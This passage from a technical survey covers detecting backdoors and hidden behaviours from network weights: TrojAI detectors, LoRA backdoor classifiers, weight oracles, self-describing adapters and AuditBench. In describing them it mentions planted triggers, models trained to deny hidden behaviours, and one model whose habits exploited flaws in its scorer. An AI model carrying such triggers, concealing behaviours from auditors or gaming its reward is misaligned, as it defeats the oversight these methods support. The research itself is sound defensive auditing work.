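A hand-designed test depends on someone guessing correctly what a backdoor does to the weights, and plausible guesses can be wrong. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that average weight size was useless for distinguishing backdoored ResNets from clean ones in the set they tested, although one might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. But when they gave a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) the size of each weight tensor (one block of weights, such as a layer's matrix) separately, it classified 64% of unseen networks correctly.

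The alternative is to treat detection as classification and train a meta-model on labelled clean and backdoored networks. Xu, Wang and colleagues introduced an early example, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, in 2019. Much like ProbeGen, its meta-classifier reads the networks' responses to learned queries rather than their weights.

### The TrojAI programme

Most of the evidence on weight-based detection comes from TrojAI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 for organisations that buy a finished network and cannot inspect its training data.

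The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task. In a typical round, research teams received networks labelled as clean or backdoored, built a detector and submitted it as a software package. The US standards institute NIST then tested the detector on networks the teams had never seen, using machines with no internet connection. According to Reese and colleagues, the organisers trained 19,264 networks for these rounds, about half of them backdoored. The networks ranged from malware detectors with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

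The distinction between clean and backdoored networks is not sharp. A clean network that often mistakes one class for another can look backdoored, and such errors caused many false alarms, so the organisers made the networks as accurate as they could. Networks can also learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

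A team from the research institute ICSI extended the summary-statistics model. Besides the usual means and extremes, the team used measures of a matrix's size, rank and singular values, computed for whole layers or single channels. Ensembles of decision trees classified the networks, with AUROC ranging from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven rounds. The detector was occasionally wrong with high confidence. AUROC does not penalise this, but a user relying on the detector's probabilities would notice it.

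### A linear classifier on a thousand weights

Huster and colleagues asked whether a weighted sum of a network's weights is enough to separate clean from backdoored networks. Their method trains one classifier per architecture, in five steps:

1. **Subtract the reference.** If all the networks started from the same pre-trained parent, subtract the parent's weights, leaving only what fine-tuning changed.
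2. **Normalise.** Divide each tensor by its standard deviation.
3. **Select tensors.** Fit a small classifier to each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out networks.
4. **Select weights.** Treat every remaining weight as a detector in its own right, compute its AUROC on the training networks, and keep the 1,000 weights for which |AUROC − 0.5| is largest.
5. **Fit a logistic regression.** The estimated probability of a backdoor is 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), where x holds the 1,000 selected weights, and w and b are the fitted coefficients.

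An optional step sorts the numbers within each tensor before the selection, to remove the effect of neuron order.

Subtracting the parent's weights helps because of the normalisation that follows. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes puts a network whose weights changed a lot on the same scale as one whose weights barely changed. Subtraction alone shifts every network by the same amount, so it can't make the two groups easier to separate. Without the subtraction, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on the 2022 object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question-answering networks.

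The table gives AUROC on the withheld networks for both methods. The average file size comes from dividing the programme's storage totals by the number of networks.

| Networks | Average size | ICSI's weight statistics | Huster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, 2022 | 149 MB | – | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 145 MB | – | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of PDF files, December 2022 | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – |
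| Object detectors, February 2023 | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, July 2023 | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 572 MB | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, August 2023 | 69 MB | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The linear classifier did well on everything except the 2023 object detectors, where the test networks had different triggers from the training networks. On the September 2022 image classifiers, it beat the best competing entry, which scored 0.96. Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, while competitors usually adapted theirs.

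SRI's gradient histograms had scored far higher than its weight histograms on the same image classifiers and on the PDF classifiers. Better weight-based methods then outscored the gradient histograms on both, reaching 0.99 without needing inputs that contain triggers.

### How many training networks it takes

Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks per architecture. The selection of weights helps explain why, since irrelevant weights can look more informative by chance when there are fewer networks. Among 10 million weights unrelated to backdoors, about 1,000 would have an AUROC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance with 50 clean and 50 backdoored training networks. With 12 of each, about 1,000 would have an AUROC above roughly 0.93 or below 0.07, and a truly informative weight could hardly stand out among them.

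A 2022 round of language networks offered 210 training networks, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left only about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers performed poorly. After the organisers released the test networks, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set and evaluated the classifiers on a further withheld set. Every classifier then scored at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77, so the shortage of examples was only part of the difficulty.

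### When sorting helps

Without sorting, the classifier depends on each weight's position in the list, so, like ProbeX, it works better on networks fine-tuned from one parent than on networks trained from separate random initializations. Sorting removes this dependence by discarding the positions. For example, the tensors (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). A sorted tensor is in effect a detailed set of quantiles, so the sorted version resembles a summary-statistics model that uses thousands of quantiles per layer instead of a few.

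Huster and colleagues compared the two versions on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate 2022 competition, and on the image classifiers that TrojAI released in September 2022. The challenge networks were trained from random weights, and the TrojAI networks from pre-trained weights. The table shows AUROC.

| Networks | Start | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
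| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, TrojAI | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, TrojAI | pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI | pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On two of the tasks with random starts, sorting turned a classifier that did no better than chance into a useful detector. For networks with a pre-trained parent, sorting discarded information that the classifier could have used. Networks with random starts do not always need sorting, though. The unsorted classifier scored 1.00 and 0.89 on TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents, which also started from random weights.

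Huster and colleagues also tried aligning the networks and using singular vectors, but neither reliably beat sorting. On small clothing classifiers they trained themselves, the sorted version needed only 20 training networks to exceed 0.95.

### Why larger networks may be harder

Reviewing the whole programme, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks when a reference set is available, but is much less effective on large, complex architectures. Trigger inversion, which searches for a change to the input that makes the network misbehave, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the networks grew. But it takes far more computation, and large language models have too many possible text triggers for the search to be feasible.

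The ICSI team found that, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, detection accuracy fell as networks got larger. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task must change noticeably to fit a backdoor, while one far larger than its task requires can spread the backdoor over many small changes that are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Huster and colleagues found some support for this in the language round of 2022. On question answering, the hardest of the tasks, their classifier did better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT networks than on RoBERTa. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to spot by using networks no larger than necessary.

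Reese and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. A larger network yields more features, and a meta-model with more features needs more example networks to avoid overfitting. The comparison also mixes architectures, and backdoors may be easier to detect in ResNets than in VGG networks, regardless of size. Training the meta-model on many more of the larger networks could show whether backdoors leave a fainter trace in them or the meta-model had too little data, but producing those networks would take a lot of compute.

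Both methods scored at least 0.95 on the question-answering networks, the largest in the table above, so the results across rounds don't show a simple decline with size either. This doesn't refute the account, because the tasks and triggers also differed between rounds, but it means size alone is a poor guide to whether detection will work.

The programme left the question open for large language models. Its two detection rounds with these models provided only 12 and 11 labelled training networks, so few that the method of Huster and colleagues would probably fail even if every backdoor left a clear trace.

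### Simple statistics against graph metanetworks

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested newer architectures on backdoored ResNet-18 networks. They trained 200 networks for each of three standard attacks. BadNets uses an opaque white patch as the trigger, Blended uses a faint version of the same patch, and WaNet warps the whole image slightly. Every backdoored network has a clean twin trained with the same recipe and random seed, and both are always in the same part of the data split. A detector therefore can't succeed by recognising training recipes that happened to correlate with backdoors.

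| Meta-model | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Flat graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 | 0.959 |
| Hierarchical, two levels | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Hierarchical, with graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Each of the first three columns gives AUROC for separating clean networks from those with one kind of backdoor. In the last column, a single meta-model had to distinguish clean networks and all three attacks. The graph transformer in the bottom row lets distant layers of the base network exchange information directly.

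Summary statistics beat the flat graph metanetwork on every attack, and on Blended and WaNet the flat version did no better than guessing. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics overfit less when examples are scarce, and that the flat version cannot easily relate distant parts of a network. The flat version's score of 0.959 on the combined task, where it trained on all three sets of backdoored networks at once, points towards the shortage of examples as the cause. With the larger training set, it evidently picked up traces that it had missed when trained on a single attack.

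Despite a high AUROC, the summary-statistics model missed 22% of the BadNets networks at its chosen threshold, compared with 2% of the Blended networks. A user worried about missed backdoors would need to set a lower threshold.

The near-perfect scores are hard to reconcile with the spare-capacity account, because 11 million weights are more than enough for CIFAR-10. But the attacks were heavy, with the trigger in 5% to 50% of each network's training images, and Fields and colleagues found that the trace in the last layer gets stronger as that share rises.

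### Backdoored adapters

LoRA adapters partly avoid the size problem, and because they hold only the changes made by fine-tuning, there is no need to subtract the parent model's weights. PEFTGuard (2025) trained a classifier on adapter weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) uses a much smaller input of 20 numbers.

These numbers describe the adapter's changes to four attention matrices in one late layer. For each change ΔW, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the team computes:

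- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the overall size of ΔW;
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁/Σσⱼ;
- the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme.

The reasoning is that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as producing "HACKED" whenever a certain word appears, and a simple rule may need only one direction of change. An adapter with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. One with values 4, 3 and 3 has the same total but a top share of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09.

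The team built separate detectors for adapters of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, language models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Each detector was a logistic regression trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. On 50 new adapters of each kind, all three detectors classified every one correctly, even though only 1% to 5% of the examples used to train the backdoored adapters contained the trigger.

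The two measures of size were the least informative, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65 when used alone, averaged over the four matrices. The most informative measure was the top share for Qwen (0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82), so a detector fitted to one model is unlikely to work on another without new training adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could partly read the backdoor itself from one Llama matrix. They translated the strongest direction of change into the words it makes more likely. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, a fragment of the planted word "HACKED" was typically among the top five. At 1%, the fragment was usually missing from the top 20, although the detector still recognised these adapters.

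A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The test also used the same two triggers as the training set. The clean adapters were trained on eight named datasets, but the team does not report what data, apart from the triggers, the backdoored ones were trained on. If the data differed, the detectors may have partly recognised the dataset rather than the backdoor.

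## Language models that answer questions about weights

A backdoor detector returns one number, which can show that a network probably has a backdoor but not what the backdoor does, or whether the network has some other fault that the detector never learned to recognise. Some meta-models therefore output program code or sentences instead of a score. The main obstacle to training them is getting labels. Anyone with test data can measure a network's accuracy, but nobody can write down step by step what an ordinary trained network does. Researchers get round this by starting from a description and making a network to fit it.

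### Recovering programs from compiled networks

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation compares every pair of positions in a sequence, like an attention pattern, and another applies a function to each position separately, like a feed-forward layer. A two-line program can count how often each letter occurs. The first line selects, for every position, all positions with the same letter, and the second counts them. Given "b a b", the program outputs 2, 1, 2.

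The Tracr compiler turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so the program is an exact label for the weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that Tracr's developers proposed using such networks to check interpretability tools, because the right explanation is known in advance. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues used these networks in 2023 to train meta-models that generate RASP code from weights.

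Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, built a decompiler that recovers RASP programs from transformer weights. They combined RASP operations at random, discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly, and compiled the rest. This produced about 533,000 pairs, each containing a program and its compiled weights. The programs have 5 to 12 lines, and the transformers have 8 to 42 weight matrices.

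The decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on a speech-to-text system. Each weight matrix becomes one token containing the matrix's shape, position, role and entries, with the entries padded with zeros to a standard length. The decompiler then writes the program as four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its inputs.

On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the output programs matched the original exactly, and 73% computed the same function. The second figure is higher because different programs can compute the same function. For example, taking the absolute value and replacing negative numbers with zero both leave a count unchanged, because a count is never negative. Some of the 73% may be functions that also appeared in training. When Thurnherr and Riesen examined 10,000 of their programs, about 60% behaved the same as at least one other, and they don't report removing such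 overlaps between the training and test sets.

Trained networks would be harder to decompile. Compiled weights are mostly zeros in a regular pattern, while training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. A compiler also places its neurons by fixed rules, so the decompiler probably never had to handle neurons in arbitrary order. Size is also a problem because the decompiler has about 1,000 times as many weights as the networks it reads. At that ratio, a network with a billion weights would need a decompiler with a trillion.

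Later work offers ways to narrow the first gap. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that translates compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work directly on small trained transformers, without a learned decompiler. They rewrite each transformer as a long RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part that is sufficient. This often produced simple programs when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. RASP is therefore suitable for describing at least some trained networks, though a meta-model would still have to learn the translation.

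### Feeding weights to a language model

Thurnherr and Riesen concede that even a correct RASP program of a dozen lines can take a person minutes to understand. An answer in plain language would be more convenient. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about one-layer transformers, each with about 2,000 weights, not counting word embeddings.

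Each row of a weight matrix in these transformers has 8 or 16 numbers. A learned linear layer turns each row into 2,048 numbers, the format the language model uses for a word, and adds a vector that marks which matrix the row came from. The language model then processes all the rows together with a question.

Kabra and colleagues first tested whether the language model could use the weights to simulate a transformer, starting with the basic operation of multiplying a matrix by a vector. For about 2,000 training steps, accuracy stayed around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It then jumped to about 92%. Without the vectors that mark each matrix, the model never learned the operation.

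The next task was to simulate a whole feed-forward block, which computes

h + W₂·GELU(W₁·h),

where h is the block's input and GELU is an activation function. Training stalled at 45%. The block adds its result to h, so h alone often gives away the answer. In a simplified case with two classes, suppose h = (3, 1) and the larger entry of the output determines the class. If the block adds (−1, 0.5), the output is (2, 1.5), and the first class wins, just as it would without the block. If the block adds (−1, 2), the output is (2, 3), and guessing from h gives the wrong class. Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier given only h, with no access to the block's weights, scored 45.1%. The language model had found the same shortcut.

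Splitting the computation into steps solved the problem. For each forward pass of the small transformer, the language model makes five passes, each of which multiplies a vector by one weight matrix. Ordinary code does everything else, including the activation functions and additions. With this method, accuracy on new transformers reached 99.0%.

The experiment showed that a language model can learn to operate on weights supplied in this form. Ordinary code could also do the multiplications exactly, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that computing them was not the point. The model still could not chain the operations together by itself, which it would need to do to follow a network's computation from input to output.

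### Detecting faults it was not trained on

For fault detection, Kabra and colleagues trained the language model on 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead neurons or unusually large attention weights. The answers are short and come from a fixed list. The roughly 4,400 training networks included healthy ones and ones with deliberate but harmless faults, such as disabled neurons or added noise, but none had a backdoor. To test a new network, the language model answers 13 of the questions, and a formula combines the answers into a suspicion score.

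On 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.93 for one type of backdoor. On a mixture of four types, its AUROC was 0.81. The table breaks down the mixture and compares the oracle with a hand-designed statistic based on the attention weights.

| Backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade weight statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
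| Weaker trace | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Different route through the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The oracle did slightly worse than the hand-designed statistic on the standard backdoor but much better on the two that the statistic missed. This matters when a defender doesn't know the attacker's method. Unlike the trained detectors of the previous section, the oracle also needed no backdoored examples. The figures are rough, since the statistic scored 0.75 rather than 0.93 in the test with only the standard backdoor.

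Kabra and colleagues trained some networks to favour a certain class whenever a certain token appeared. This harmless fault closely resembles a backdoor, so the oracle had more relevant practice than the phrase "harmless faults" suggests.

It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. A linear classifier on its early layers already reached an AUROC of 0.88 for backdoors. When Kabra and colleagues started training from the version that had learned to simulate transformers, AUROC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Detection seems to rely mainly on statistical features of the weights. A much smaller meta-model trained on the same faults might do as well, but the researchers did not test one.

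The false-alarm rate is a more immediate problem. On the standard backdoor, the oracle caught 94% of backdoored networks while wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones. Suppose, as in the opening section's example, that one network in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 networks, the oracle would flag 94 of the 100 backdoored ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged network has a backdoor is then

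94 / (94 + 19,980) ≈ 0.0047,

or about 1 in 214. The oracle could still serve as a first filter, since it would clear four-fifths of the networks and miss only six backdoored ones. For half of the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which is far too low to measure with 50 clean networks.

Much larger networks would also need a different input format. Encoding Llama 2 7B with one token per matrix row would take about 1.4 million tokens. Kabra and colleagues expect full matrices to become impractical as input beyond a few million weights.

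### General-purpose models reading raw numbers

The strongest general-purpose language models can do some of this without special training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra read a small network's weights and named the game the network had learned to play. GPT-6 Astra also edited 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%.

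Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools, the weights of image classifiers as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly inferred that one classifier had been trained for only about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it gave CIFAR-10 as its answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food too. Its best guess was still CIFAR-10 after Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer's arrays.

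In another test, Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs. Claude could still tell from the weights that the four vehicle outputs belong together. But it named the classes from memory, in their usual order, so it was wrong about every pair it interpreted.

Most of these tests were single runs, and Takehi and colleagues gave their model more help, labelling the input channels in the game test and allowing code or trial runs in several others. Ahmed's results are therefore no evidence against the edits by GPT-6 Astra, but they mean that correctly naming a well-known dataset is weak evidence that a model has understood the weights.

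### Training a model to describe its own change

Another approach avoids feeding in the weights at all, by having the fine-tuned model describe itself. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, M₁ to Mₙ, so that each copy Mᵢ has a known change with description yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise

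−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A),

where q is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" The copies stay fixed, so A has to learn to make any of them give the right answer. Afterwards, an auditor can attach A to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same question.

Adding the adapter to the fine-tuned model stretches the definition of a meta-model. Each layer of the combined model computes (W + ΔW + ΔA)·h, where h is the layer's input, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning and ΔA is the change from the adapter. The fine-tuning therefore affects the answer only by changing the activations, through the term ΔW·h, while the model processes the question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations.

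They tested two kinds of change. In the first, each copy brought up one topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. In the second, each copy had learned from 100 stories about one invented news event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for a base model with 4 billion weights, on 100 unseen copies of each kind:

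| Adapter trained on | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was very good at its own task and almost useless at the other. The topic adapter was more flexible within its own task, where it still scored about 4.6 when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, but none of the 100 test answers was right for any of five base models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour. A model may be able to recognise a trigger without storing a copy of it. An auditor may therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour without learning what triggers it.

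### Broader training and false reports

Goel and colleagues expected more varied training to help, and Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Introspection Adapters*. They used a 70-billion-weight model and about 600 fine-tuned copies with six kinds of implanted behaviour, from harmless quirks to dangerous advice. In a second stage, they trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

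The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that were further trained to deny them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. The agent identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In a separate family of base models, the rate of correct reports on unseen behaviours of familiar kinds rose with model size, from 38% at 0.6 billion weights to 77% at 14 billion.

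Training on more kinds of behaviour helped less with unfamiliar models. With the 14-billion-weight base model, going from one kind to seven raised correct reports from 21% to 64% on familiar kinds. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 2% to 10% with five kinds and then levelled off. The reports can also miss the purpose that a model's habits share. One test model had learned 52 habits that all served to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The adapter reported 16 of these habits but never their shared purpose.

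Shenoy and colleagues warn that their adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's training set. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) measured this on seven other fine-tuned models. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the adapter missed the behaviour, over 95% of its answers described a wrong one. A fluent, consistent report is therefore little evidence on its own, and an auditor should test the model for the reported behaviour.

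Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This method detected all seven behaviours and made about half as many false reports. Its use is limited because models from public repositories often come without their fine-tuning data. The adapter could still help an auditor who has the data, because it also reported broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training examples.

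One problem with shared adapters is memorisation. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained in the original way had memorised its training models within 300 steps. To create extra examples without fine-tuning more models, they averaged the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models and trained the adapter to describe both behaviours. This raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

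### Reading the change without running the model

All these self-reports require running the fine-tuned model. Language models that read activations also require this, including the one in *Meta-Models* (2024), which learned to recognise lying from another model's activations. A model that reads activations may miss a backdoor unless the input contains the trigger, which a model that reads weights doesn't need.

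*LoRAcles* trains a language model to read the weights of a LoRA adapter and answer questions about it. To make labels easy to obtain, it trains adapters on small sets of documents and uses questions about those documents as training data. Performance improved steadily as the number of adapters grew to 100,000. The system achieved the best results to date on AuditBench and was the first to describe, with some success, triggers that depend on a message's meaning. It still describes behaviours that don't exist, and it reports only the most prominent changes.

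A language model that answers questions about weights can also produce plausible answers without using the weights. The documentation for one version, *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, describes a setting in which the output hardly depended on which adapter the reader received. Researchers can test for this by supplying the wrong adapter and checking whether the score falls.

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) ran this check on several methods in *From LoRA to Language*. Each method had to reconstruct a document of instructions from an adapter that stored it. The table shows the share of key instructions that each method recovered.

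| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Writer with text retrieved using the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Same, plus a learned encoding of the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Adapter running in its base model, plus retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% |

In the second row, swapping the encoded weights made no difference, so the writer must have relied on the retrieved text. Swadha and colleagues calculate that the encoding conveyed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of text. Identifying one of the 11,000 training documents would take 13.4 bits. The weights did contain information that identified the document, because a classifier that read them picked the right one from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. The writer had failed to learn to turn the weights into text.

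Running the adapter worked far better, but only because the adapter had stored the text. Most adapters are trained on examples of behaviour, not on a document that describes it. Running adapters of this kind recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions, although the adapters provided about half the benefit of having the document in the prompt.

For these adapters, Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent run the base and adapted models side by side and write down how their behavior differed, without reading any weights. When they planted arbitrary rules in adapters for a household game, the agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions.

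## Generalisation to architectures and sizes absent from training

Most of the tests described so far used base networks with the same architecture as the meta-model's training networks. That is a serious restriction, because Ma and colleagues point out that the largest networks are the rarest, and that training a meta-model costs more as its base networks grow. Ideally, a developer would train a meta-model on thousands of small, cheap networks and then apply it to a large one. The large network could be unfamiliar in four ways:

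- a new width, with more or fewer neurons in the same layers;
- a new depth, with more or fewer layers;
- a new member of a familiar family, such as a vision transformer with an untried combination of width, depth and number of attention heads;
- a new family, such as a transformer when all the training networks were convolutional.

### Accepting a network without predicting well on it

A meta-model that takes a fixed-length list of weights can't process a network with a different number of weights. The summary-statistics model accepts layers of any width but has no inputs for the statistics of an extra layer. Graph metanetworks accept networks of any width and depth.

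A meta-model may run on a network of a new size, but its output may not be accurate. A standard graph metanetwork sums over messages and then over neurons, so a wider base network can produce sums far outside the range that occurred in training, and training does not determine the meta-model's output for those sums. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim et al., 2023) reported an early test that trained on image classifiers with narrow hidden layers and tested on wider ones. All the networks were small, with between 970 and 87,658 weights. Ma and colleagues write that such early tests, on networks only a small factor wider than the training ones, had limited success.

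### Widening a network without changing its function

Ma and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, starts from the fact that networks of different widths can compute the same function. Take the two-neuron network f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−2x) again. Copy each hidden neuron, and halve the outgoing weights so that the two copies together contribute as much as the original did:

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) + 1.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−2x) + 0.5·ReLU(−2x).

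| | Two neurons | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2, −2 |
| Outgoing weights | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| f(2) | 6 | 6 |
| f(−1) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of incoming weights | −1 | −2 |
| Mean of incoming weights | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean of outgoing weights | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of outgoing weights × number of hidden neurons | 4 | 4 |

The sum over neurons doubles although the function is the same, so a meta-model that relies on sums could predict two different accuracies for one function. The mean of the incoming weights doesn't change. The mean of the outgoing weights does, because duplication halves them, but multiplying each one by the number of neurons that feed into the output layer corrects for this. Ma and colleagues therefore make three changes to a graph metanetwork:

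1. Rescale the weights by fan-in. Each weight is multiplied by the number of neurons in the layer it comes from, W̄ = n·W, before the meta-model processes it.
2. Average the messages that reach a neuron instead of adding them.
3. Average the neurons of each hidden layer separately in the readout. The final prediction uses these layer means, along with the features of every input and output neuron.

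With all three changes, duplication has no effect on the prediction. In a numerical check, the predictions for original and duplicated networks differed by at most 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. Removing any one of the changes made the difference at least a thousand times larger.

The changes have no drawback at a fixed width, because rescaling and averaging only multiply intermediate results by constants, which training can compensate for, and separate layer means contain more information than one overall sum.

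Adding dead neurons, whose weights are all zero, also widens a network without changing its function. Adding two here would leave the sum of incoming weights at −1 but halve the mean. Averages are the better choice only if wider networks tend to have more neurons of the same kinds, rather than the same neurons plus idle ones, which depends on how developers train them.

### Uneven copies and similar functions

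The copies always have the same output, so they need not share a weight equally. In the example, the outgoing weight of 3 could become 2 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 1.5. An unequal split can still change the output of a meta-model with the three changes, because the meta-model applies a learned nonlinear function to each weight separately. For instance, if that function squared the rescaled outgoing weights, the mean of the squares would rise from 20 to 22.

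Ma and colleagues' second design, the matrix-product version, prevents this by using the weights only as multipliers. The message from neuron j to neuron i is

mⱼ→ᵢ = W̄ᵢⱼ·A·hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the list of numbers attached to neuron j and A is a learned matrix. Two copies with weights 2 and 1 then contribute 2h + 1h = 3h, just as the single neuron did. A version that passes messages only forwards ignores every such division of the weights. With backward messages too, the model ignores only divisions that give every copy of a neuron the same total outgoing weight.

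Networks trained separately are never exact copies of each other, so invariance is not enough. The meta-model should also be continuous, meaning that it gives nearly the same prediction for networks with nearly the same function. Comparing weights one by one is a poor way to measure how similar two networks' functions are. For example, suppose a layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, every weight is +1/1,024 or −1/1,024, and the rows are orthogonal. Rescaling by fan-in turns every weight into +1 or −1, which is far from zero. But the original layer shrinks any activation vector to 1/32 of its length because the positive and negative terms largely cancel, so it behaves almost like a layer of zeros.

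A meta-model that processes the weights individually can make very different predictions for these two layers. The matrix-product version multiplies by the weights as the base network does, so the same cancellation occurs inside the meta-model. Ma and colleagues prove that this version's predictions are continuous in the spectral norm, which measures the most a matrix can stretch its input. It can probably represent fewer functions at a fixed width, though the team observed no loss of performance in any experiment.

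### Maximal-update parameterization

Whether wide networks resemble narrow ones also depends on how they were trained. In a wider layer, each neuron sums more terms, so the same learning rate can change its output by more. Under PyTorch's default settings, which Ma and colleagues call standard parameterization, networks of different widths therefore train differently, and the best learning rate changes with width.

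Maximal-update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as width changes, so that training has a similar effect on the neurons at every width. With the optimiser AdamW, for example, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the hidden and output layers but not of the first layer. The output layer's starting weights also shrink faster with width than they do by default. Developers use μP to tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

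μP places no restriction on a network of any single width, because its constants can be chosen to match the default settings there. It only fixes how training at other widths should relate to training at that one. For networks with one hidden layer, Ma and colleagues show that the weights attached to each neuron then behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same at every width. Averaging over more draws gives nearly the same result, while adding them up gives a larger one, so this also explains why averages suit networks that nobody widened by copying.

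### Results up to 42 times the training width

Ma and colleagues trained each meta-model on networks of one width and tested it on wider networks, all trained from their own random starting weights.

| Task | Training networks | Training width | Largest test width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the digit a network stores | 51,000 | 24 | 1,024 | 42.7 |
| Identify the clothing item a network stores | 56,000 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
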